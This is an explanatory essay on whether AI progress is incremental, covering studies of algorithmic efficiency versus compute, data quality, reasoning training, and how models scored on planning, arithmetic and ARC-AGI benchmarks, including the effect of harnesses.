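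Patel uses robotics as a test of whether AI can learn as people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that a person with very little training can do useful work with today's robots by remote control. He argues that hardware is therefore not the main obstacle, and that an AI that learned like a person would largely solve robotics. Without such an AI, companies have to go into "a thousand different homes" to collect examples of picking up dishes and folding laundry.

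The remote-control example shows that the hardware is good enough for many chores. It is less clear that the missing part is an algorithm, because the operator has had decades of practice with their own hands. A robot company could try to make up for that practice with enough recordings, and RoboJEPA's steady improvement gives some reason to think this would help. But the comparison with a toddler supports Patel, since a toddler manages without recordings from other bodies.

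### Whether these are incremental changes

The methods that reduce the amount of training text a model needs are incremental. Weight decay and ensembles are decades old, and they leave the transformer and next-token prediction unchanged. Diffusion replaces the training objective, but ordinary models may be able to get the same benefit without it. Vision-language-action models are also incremental, because they are existing models fine-tuned to produce a new kind of output.

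JEPA is harder to classify because its objective makes it a paradigm shift, but almost everything else about RoboJEPA is familiar. RoboJEPA is a transformer that predicts the next step in a sequence, trained by gradient descent on as much data as its developers could collect, and larger models do better. The new objective also hasn't made JEPA models as data-efficient as humans. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 18,000 hours, and V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 50 times as many hours of video.

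Researchers have also begun to combine the two approaches. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined system answered questions about videos better than other systems of its size on several tests. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) describes a robot system that adds feature prediction to a pretrained vision-language model, and another whose predictor starts from the weights of the language model Qwen. Such systems add an objective to the current paradigm, much as reinforcement learning did, so they count as incremental even though that objective comes from one of the paradigm's main critics.

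## How much past progress came from small changes, large changes and compute

The case for incremental progress rests on precedent, so it matters how much of language models' improvement since 2012 came from small changes, large changes and compute. Several groups have tried to measure this, but they disagree, partly because a change that saves little compute in a small network can save a great deal in a large one.

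### Measuring an improvement in compute

Suppose an old training method takes 100 units of compute to reach a certain score, and a new one takes 25. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because the old one takes four times as much compute to match it. Researchers can use this measure to compare changes as different as a new kind of layer and a better training schedule.

If a new method's gain is 4 at every scale, a laboratory that would have used 10,000 units of compute can now get the same performance with 2,500. But a gain can also grow with compute. Another method might cut 100 units to 50 and 10,000 units to 500, a gain of 2 in a small experiment and 20 in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function f(C). A model trained the new way with compute C/f(C) performs as well as one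 trained the old way with compute C.

The historical record is hard to interpret when a method's gains grow with the size of the training run. If laboratories adopt such a method once and then enlarge their training runs every year, its measured gain also rises every year, which can look like a series of new methods.

### The record of published models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, amount of training text and year of publication. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain in efficiency of about 22,000 times. Over the same period, the compute developers used grew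 about a millionfold.

Ho and colleagues divided the credit for the falling error using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages their contributions. More compute, in the form of larger models and more text, accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, and better methods for 5–40%. The split depends on which models one compares. Compute gets about 59% of the credit for the progress from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 one, and about 93% for the progress from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. The transformer itself brought an estimated 7.2-fold gain, only about a fifth of the total gain from methods on a logarithmic scale.

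These estimates are shaky because no comparison in the data shows a gain near 22,000-fold, and the formula can't separate better algorithms from better training text. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that developers with the most data may also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of data and methods. As a first pass, Whitfill estimates that Ho and colleagues overstate the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. In that case, the compute needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Anson Ho later called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

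### Retraining old and new designs

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can train an old design and a new one on the same text. Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped its components one at a time, and measured the compute it needed to reach a fixed error:

| Newer component | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the vectors before attention | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
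| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function in the feed-forward networks | The older GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The original schedule | Under 1.05 |

The combined gains were smaller than these figures suggest. Multiplying the separate estimates for four changes made since 2017 gives a gain of 3.55 times, but undoing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33 times. The full set of changes, including the move to the transformer, gave a gain of 7.9 times instead of the predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare undoing one change at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run far worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*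 (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also reports modest gains from small changes, up to 3.5 times in combination.

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for gains that grow with compute. They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a recurrent design that was a standard choice for language models before 2017. For networks of each kind, they fitted the error L to the compute C with

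L = 1.9 + A/C^α

Here 1.9 is the error that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's error falls faster as compute increases. Setting the two errors equal gives a gain proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. The gain nearly doubles each time C increases tenfold. On the fitted curves, it was 7.9 at a high error, 29 at a lower one, and about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. A transformer without the four later changes had almost the same exponent as a modern one, so those changes helped by a similar, modest factor at every size tested.

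The other growing gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. Influential advice from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, was to put most of any extra compute into a larger model. With 100 times the compute, a developer following it would make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. Under a 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, the developer would increase both roughly tenfold. Following the older advice wastes little compute on small models but a lot on large ones.

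At the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The move to transformers contributed 352 times, the rebalancing 3.7 times, and everything else about 2.6 times. Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add up, so one can express each as a share of the total. The share of the two growing gains is

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 7.17 / 8.12 ≈ 0.88

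The transformer alone accounts for 72% and the rebalancing for 16%, which leaves 12% for all the other changes in the calculation.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figure of 3,360 applies to training runs about 100,000 times larger than the largest LSTM run. In Epoch AI's article, Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating". If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, though the two growing gains would still make up most of it. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

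The smaller changes' share may also be too low. Much of the 2.6 comes from an assumed twofold gain for mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many feed-forward networks and send each token through only a few. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later work that finds this gain is sevenfold for large training runs and grows with compute. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the smaller changes' share from 12% to about 24%.

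The choice of baseline matters even more. When ever-larger transformers with mixture-of-experts layers are all built the same way, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A chart of steady "algorithmic progress" can therefore come from the earlier invention of the transformer and a growing compute budget.

### Better training text

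Training data may have mattered more than model design, but Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations. The 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold gain over the 2019 text, and the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain over the 2019 recipe. Judging by their yearly figures, changing both together gave about a 15-fold gain, well below the 44-fold gain expected if the separate gains multiplied.

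Much of the gain came from more careful filtering. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were training classifiers to pick out the text that would most improve a model. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, with reinforcement learning and some recent architectural changes as partial exceptions.

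These models were small too, and Patel and Han think the balance may change with scale. A large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text, so filtering may help it less. But changes to the model may help it more, because many of them stop large training runs from failing or running out of memory. An experiment on a few chips doesn't measure the benefit of preventing failures that happen only on thousands of chips.

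### Frontier models since 2022

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes the scores of 809 full-sized models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Its regression divides each model's performance into four parts: training compute, methods shared across the industry, methods specific to the developer, and whatever those three don't explain.

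At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. Corrected for guessing, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). More compute contributed 2.9, so it could account for the whole improvement. Shared methods added 0.7 and the developer's own methods 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracted 1.3.

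Methods mattered much more for small models. Progress shared across developers over about two years was equivalent to 7.5 times more compute, and the most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, got about 60 times as much from their compute as small developers did. Even two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in compute efficiency. Some of these differences may arise because small models can learn from text that larger models wrote, and the usual figures leave out the compute that went into the larger models.

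The study provides little evidence about the transformer, which was already standard by 2022. It also excludes reasoning models, because the data don't record the compute these models use while answering. Its end point is therefore GPT-4.5, a very large model released when developers were already turning to reinforcement learning. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

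### What reasoning training added

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a rough estimate of the part these studies leave out. It fits a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three science and mathematics tests and several models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

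Some of this gain comes from spending more compute on each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Comparing the two modes suggests that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. The estimate of the gain also assumes that each reasoning model was developed from a particular earlier model, which the companies haven't confirmed.

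A tenfold gain is still large for a change that left the network and its pretraining unchanged, and it is several times what Gundlach and colleagues measured for the four post-2017 changes together. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that its index of model capabilities rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, but they publish too little about it for anyone to estimate a trend. It is also unclear whether the gain grows with scale. Forethought thinks it probably does, since small models succeed too rarely to learn much from rewards.

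### Many small gains or one large one

Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, and attribute this largely to "many incremental changes that stack up" rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. They give one citation for this and no breakdown. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain up to 2023 to one new architecture and the compute that made it effective.

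Yearly rates of progress can't settle the matter, because they don't show how many inventions produced them. They are also very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress from test scores. It finds that progress at a fixed training budget ranges from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its capability scale, but it has too little data to test whether gains grow with compute. Ho's best guess is that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. He doubts that differences in their algorithms could explain so much, and credits better data and gains that grow with scale.

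There is also evidence that smaller changes added up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress made it about 700 times cheaper to reach GPT-2's prediction error between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the move from LSTMs can't have contributed. But GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, and the saving may not carry over to the largest models.

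Gundlach and colleagues have better evidence about architecture, but Genewein and colleagues' claim becomes more plausible if "incremental changes" include better data, rebalancing and reasoning training, all of which keep most of the existing system.

If most past progress came from many small gains, developers can hope to close the remaining gaps the same way, without waiting for a breakthrough, but critics have a precedent for saying a new architecture is needed if most of it came from a single one. The transformer was a paradigm shift because it replaced the core architecture of language models, even though it kept gradient descent and could be trained on the same next-token task. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on finding new architectures.

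But the defenders' best example, multi-step reasoning, came after the transformer and didn't require replacing it. Defenders have also always argued for small changes combined with more compute, and an architecture whose advantage grows with compute supports the part about compute. However, this kind of progress needs ever-larger budgets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues warn that progress may slow if compute stops growing so fast, as do Mertens and colleagues.

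Gains that grow with model size also make a large change harder to recognise when it first appears. In the smallest experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was less than tenfold. Olmo Hybrid's projected saving is much smaller but also grows with model size, so its importance may not be clear until someone trains a much larger hybrid.

### Why a cheaper model can have the same gaps

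A compute-equivalent gain compares two ways of reaching the same result, so it assumes the old method would get there with enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that if the old method stops improving before that point, the gain may be undefined. Critics think no amount of compute would let current methods close gaps such as continual learning. A model's weights stay frozen after release even if it needed only a thousandth of the compute to reach a given prediction error.

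The switch from LSTMs to transformers brought the largest efficiency gain in this history, but LSTMs are better suited to state tracking than transformers that answer immediately. This difference barely affects average prediction error, because few words in ordinary text depend on state tracking.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar distinction in an economic model of AI research. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks it can perform at all. The tasks complement each other, so the ones AI can't do limit research output. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, if AI could do half of the tasks, even unlimited compute would raise output to only about six times what people could produce alone. The figure depends on how easily one task can substitute for another,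 but making AI more efficient wouldn't remove the limit.

Efficiency figures can also understate a change that adds an ability. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and the ability to handle images as changes that efficiency doesn't really measure. For example, the figure of 10 times for reasoning training is an average over uneven gains, which were large in mathematics but almost zero on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken.

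## Benchmarks built to expose the gaps, and how scores on them changed

Several critics have built tests that can show whether a model has gained an ability it lacked, which a saving in compute doesn't show. The tests use problems that people or simple programs could solve but language models could not. Scores on most of these tests have since risen steeply. The reasons are harder to find out, because the companies with the highest scores rarely say how they trained their models.

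### Block stacking in disguise

PlanBench is a planning test that Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022. In its best-known problems, a model must plan a series of moves to arrange a few blocks on a table into specified stacks. A program checks that every move is legal and that the plan reaches the goal. Textbooks and websites contain many such problems, so the designers also made a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, with the same rules but different names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and placing it on another becomes "overcome". A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions.

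*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) tested several models on 600 problems of each kind. The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems and under 1% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of plain problems that needed 20 to 40 moves. In an earlier study by the same group, 39 of 50 people produced a valid plan for a plain problem.

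The main known difference between o1-preview and its predecessors is that OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Later models became much better planners. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used harder problems from a planning competition and found that GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered every language model's score, though by less than in earlier studies, so the models still relied partly on familiar words.

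### Apple's two challenges

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a similar argument about arithmetic. They turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did slightly worse on the new versions than on the originals, and far worse when the researchers added a remark that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Such remarks lowered accuracy by about 65 percentage points for the weakest model and 17.5 for o1-preview. The researchers suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

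The result with new names and numbers is weak evidence for this. On a set of 100 questions, a model that is right 90% of the time will often score anywhere from 84% to 96% by chance, and GPT-4o's average fell by only 0.3 points. The irrelevant remarks revealed a real weakness, although every number in a school problem usually matters, so a model has some reason to use it. Later evidence counts against the general claim. Faisal (2026) says in *ARC Prize 2026* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could do by imitating published steps.

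The Tower of Hanoi result that Marcus cites comes from a second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper used four puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise one step at a time. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on easy versions. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

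Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of these failures came from the test. One puzzle asks how to get pairs of people across a river. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had counted the models' answers as wrong. The Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. At about ten tokens per move, the answer would need over 300,000 tokens, several times the limit in the experiment. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, the models wrote correct programs.

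The length limit can't explain every failure, because the models were already failing at around ten discs, which take only 1,023 moves. But writing a well-known program is also easier than working through its steps. The most useful evidence comes from later experiments by Meyerson and colleagues and by Pushkin and Abbé. The collapse Apple found was real for one model answering in one go, but in these experiments similar models solved much larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi and of Apple's checkers puzzle once software had split the work into separate calls.

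### Chollet's grid puzzles

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks test generalization. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he wanted tasks that nobody could prepare for and that require very little background knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape, or to extend a line until it meets an obstacle.

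*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ARC puzzles assume only what children typically know by age four, such as that objects persist and how to count a few of them. Two people who tried the first version's hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Language models scored poorly on that version, ARC-AGI-1, for five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, even though brute-force search programs had reached up to 50%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). For each puzzle in the higher-scoring run, o3 made 1,024 attempts and generated about 57 million tokens, at an estimated cost of $4,560, compared with about $5 for a person. A year later, GPT-5.2 scored about 90% for roughly $12 a puzzle, though much of the saving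 came from making fewer attempts in parallel.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and nobody measured how much that helped. ARC Prize noted that the version OpenAI later released was not trained directly on those puzzles and used less compute for each answer.

Chollet saw the result as confirming his view that scaling was not enough. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results", he wrote, and he called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" that was "not merely incremental". He was right that scaling alone was not enough. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), even the newest language models still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026 if they couldn't reason before answering. But reasoning training is an incremental change, and defenders of the current paradigm predict that such changes can bring breakthroughs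 in what models can do. They do have to accept that reasoning training mattered as much as the compute.

### What very small networks can do

A network with 7 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth the size of a large language model, has solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1. This is the Tiny Recursive Model, which won Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau the top paper award in the 2025 ARC Prize competition. Given a puzzle x, it keeps a draft answer y and a set of working numbers z, and repeatedly applies the same small network f:

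z ← f(x, y, z), repeated several times

y ← f(y, z)

The model can go through this cycle up to 16 times, correcting its draft as it goes. This lets a shallow network compute in many sequential steps, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning.

The recursion may not be what matters most, however. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an ordinary small transformer that scored 44% on the public puzzles after an hour and a half of training on a single graphics card. Like the recursive model, it had no pretraining on text and learned from the example pairs of the puzzles it had to solve. On the harder second version of the test, the two models scored 7% and 8%. These networks can only solve ARC puzzles, but they show that solving almost half of the first version's public puzzles requires neither a huge model nor a new architecture.

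### The second version and the prize

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps its predecessor's format but requires applying several rules at once, so a typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's competition, which limits the hardware entrants can use, scored 24%. It used a model with 4 billion parameters that was trained on artificial puzzles and then trained further on the examples in each test puzzle.

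Commercial models had no such limit and soon overtook it. Late in 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a puzzle. Poetiq put the same model in a harness that repeatedly checks and revises its answers, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 a puzzle. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, in The Decoder, reports that by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, and 97.5% on the benchmark's first version.

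Some of this rise probably came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate and solve thousands of them, check the solutions automatically, and train it on the reasoning that worked. Chollet and colleagues found signs of similar training in Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose reasoning correctly matched the numbers in a grid to ARC's colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC material, but could not say how much this had helped.

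In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues predicted that engineering would be enough to reach high accuracy on these puzzles, but that reaching it efficiently would take "fundamental science and new ideas". Eleven months later, four teams had passed the competition's 85% threshold on limited hardware without internet access. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize.

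*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Several agents write and test programs that could produce the grids, and another agent inspects and revises the results. To fit the model onto four modest graphics cards, the team removed some of its parts and stored much of the rest at three bits per weight. The team also applied reinforcement learning to recorded attempts. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, and Frieder credits many complementary choices, none of them decisive. This is unusually direct evidence for the incremental view, because the methods are public and each modifies something that already existed.

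Marcus could fairly claim some credit too, since the agents solve puzzles by writing explicit programs. Case and Danger went further in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, building a solver with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. Combined with the previous year's winning network, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Purely symbolic methods therefore need very little compute but still score far below language models that write code.

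### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, ARC Prize hired game developers to make 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Without instructions, the player has to work out the controls, rules and aim by experiment, then use what they learn in later levels, which combine ideas from earlier ones.

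The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, then

level score = (h/a)²

up to a limit slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level the model doesn't finish scores zero. Because of the squaring, a model could finish every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline and still score only 63%.

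ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. The human baseline for each level also comes only from people who completed that level. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. To see why models did so poorly, ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by two slightly later models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined the two actions to paint the target. Both models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout. In another game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level by luck with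 a wrong theory of what clicking did, then kept the theory and got stuck on the second level. LeCun would expect failures like these from a system without a world model.

Scores then rose faster than on either earlier version. The table gives commercial models' results on the hidden games. The adapter is software that lets a model use its developer's own methods for managing long conversations.

| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
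|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

### How much the harness matters

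OpenAI's engineers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but could barely play these games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again from a list of past moves and its own short notes. When the list grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. The engineers turned on two ordinary settings, one that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting it off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

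The effect on GPT-6 Astra was larger still. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. With the adapter, they are all between 96.7% and 99.9%, even when the model does no private reasoning. This suggests that keeping a full record of the game helps at least as much as keeping the reasoning, and it means that most of the apparent gap in September was a memory problem that existing software could fix.

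According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer as fair, but objects to a harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It argues for keeping the standard harness because a generally intelligent system should manage with only its own notes, and because identical conditions make models comparable.

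His distinction matters because a custom harness can make a weak player look strong. With a harness that Duke University researchers developed on three public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one new game and stayed at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got about 99% from Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 by having the models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened in the game and use it to plan. But anyone can study the public games in advance, and Zeng and Wang's team reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better score.

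Tufa Labs won a mid-year prize with a small open model that plays by writing Python. According to ARC Prize, the lab reported that hand-made tools hurt performance and that better base models accounted for much of the improvement. Tufa Labs went on to win the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

### What Astra did better than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need far more trial and error than a person, so action efficiency would still distinguish AI from people.

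In the games, Astra kept notes in its own shorthand. One entry recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Others listed planned moves in order. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote programs for individual games, including one that modelled the patrols in a maze and another that compared its predictions with what happened. Together, the notes and programs form a world model in LeCun's sense, since they predict the results of actions, and Astra used them to plan. They are also explicit and symbolic, as Marcus recommends. But Astra is a language model, and it produced them as needed, without an architecture designed for the purpose.

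Astra cost more than human players. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they finished it. This difference may not last, since the price of o3's result on the first version fell by a factor of several hundred within a year. Counting actions also leaves out everything the model learned beforehand. Chollet's definition concerns how much new experience a system needs given what it already knows, and Astra knows far more than the people it beat, though the games' designers tried to make that knowledge useless.

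### What caused the jumps

The harness experiments isolate a cause because the weights stay the same, but the jumps in score between commercial models can't be traced to a single cause. Anthropic has not explained how Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record, and OpenAI hasn't published how GPT-6 Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol. Either company could have changed the architecture, the amount of compute, the training data or all three.

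Practice on similar games is one plausible cause. The Decoder points out that Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the format became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be a fluke and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Ning agreed that there was some broader gain. Most likely, Opus 5 became somewhat better at unfamiliar games in general and much better at games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

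If so, critics can say that the model acquired a skill and not the ability to acquire skills. That argument is harder to make about the hidden games than about the grid puzzles, because ARC Prize deliberately designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones and from each other. Practice can't teach a player what a new game is about. It could teach a general habit of exploring, forming a theory and testing it, but that habit is much of what the test was meant to measure.

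Frieder's system, which also competed on ARC-AGI-3, helps fill in what the companies leave out. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with one graphics card. Each agent tests its guesses in short bursts of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files. The system does no training on the test games. Chollet would not count the score as a measure of general intelligence because the harness is specific to the competition. But the score does show that a known model of the current kind can play most of these games well, so the commercial results can be explained without assuming a secret new architecture.

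### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Defenders point out that each time models solved an ARC test, a harder one replaced it. The first version lasted five years, the second about sixteen months, and the third six months if a result that used an adapter counts. Critics answer that a company also changes the standard when it trains on similar puzzles, spends thousands of dollars or changes the harness.

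Chollet has a better defence than most critics because he set out his criterion in advance. In December 2024 he wrote that we will know artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks "that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI". By that standard, a new test is legitimate as long as ordinary people can pass it. ARC Prize also said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this when Astra saturated it. It gave good reasons. The games are small and closed, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing changes while the player thinks. Most also take a person only a few minutes, so success is weak evidence that a model could learn a job over six months.

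The planned successor fits the criterion less well. ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test what its organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, according to Faisal. Most people rarely invent anything, and if they can't pass the new test either, it will no longer measure an ability that humans have and AI lacks. Critics looking for such a gap may find it more easily in longer tasks with less clear-cut feedback, such as learning to edit videos for one client.

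## What deployed systems are made of and what they can do

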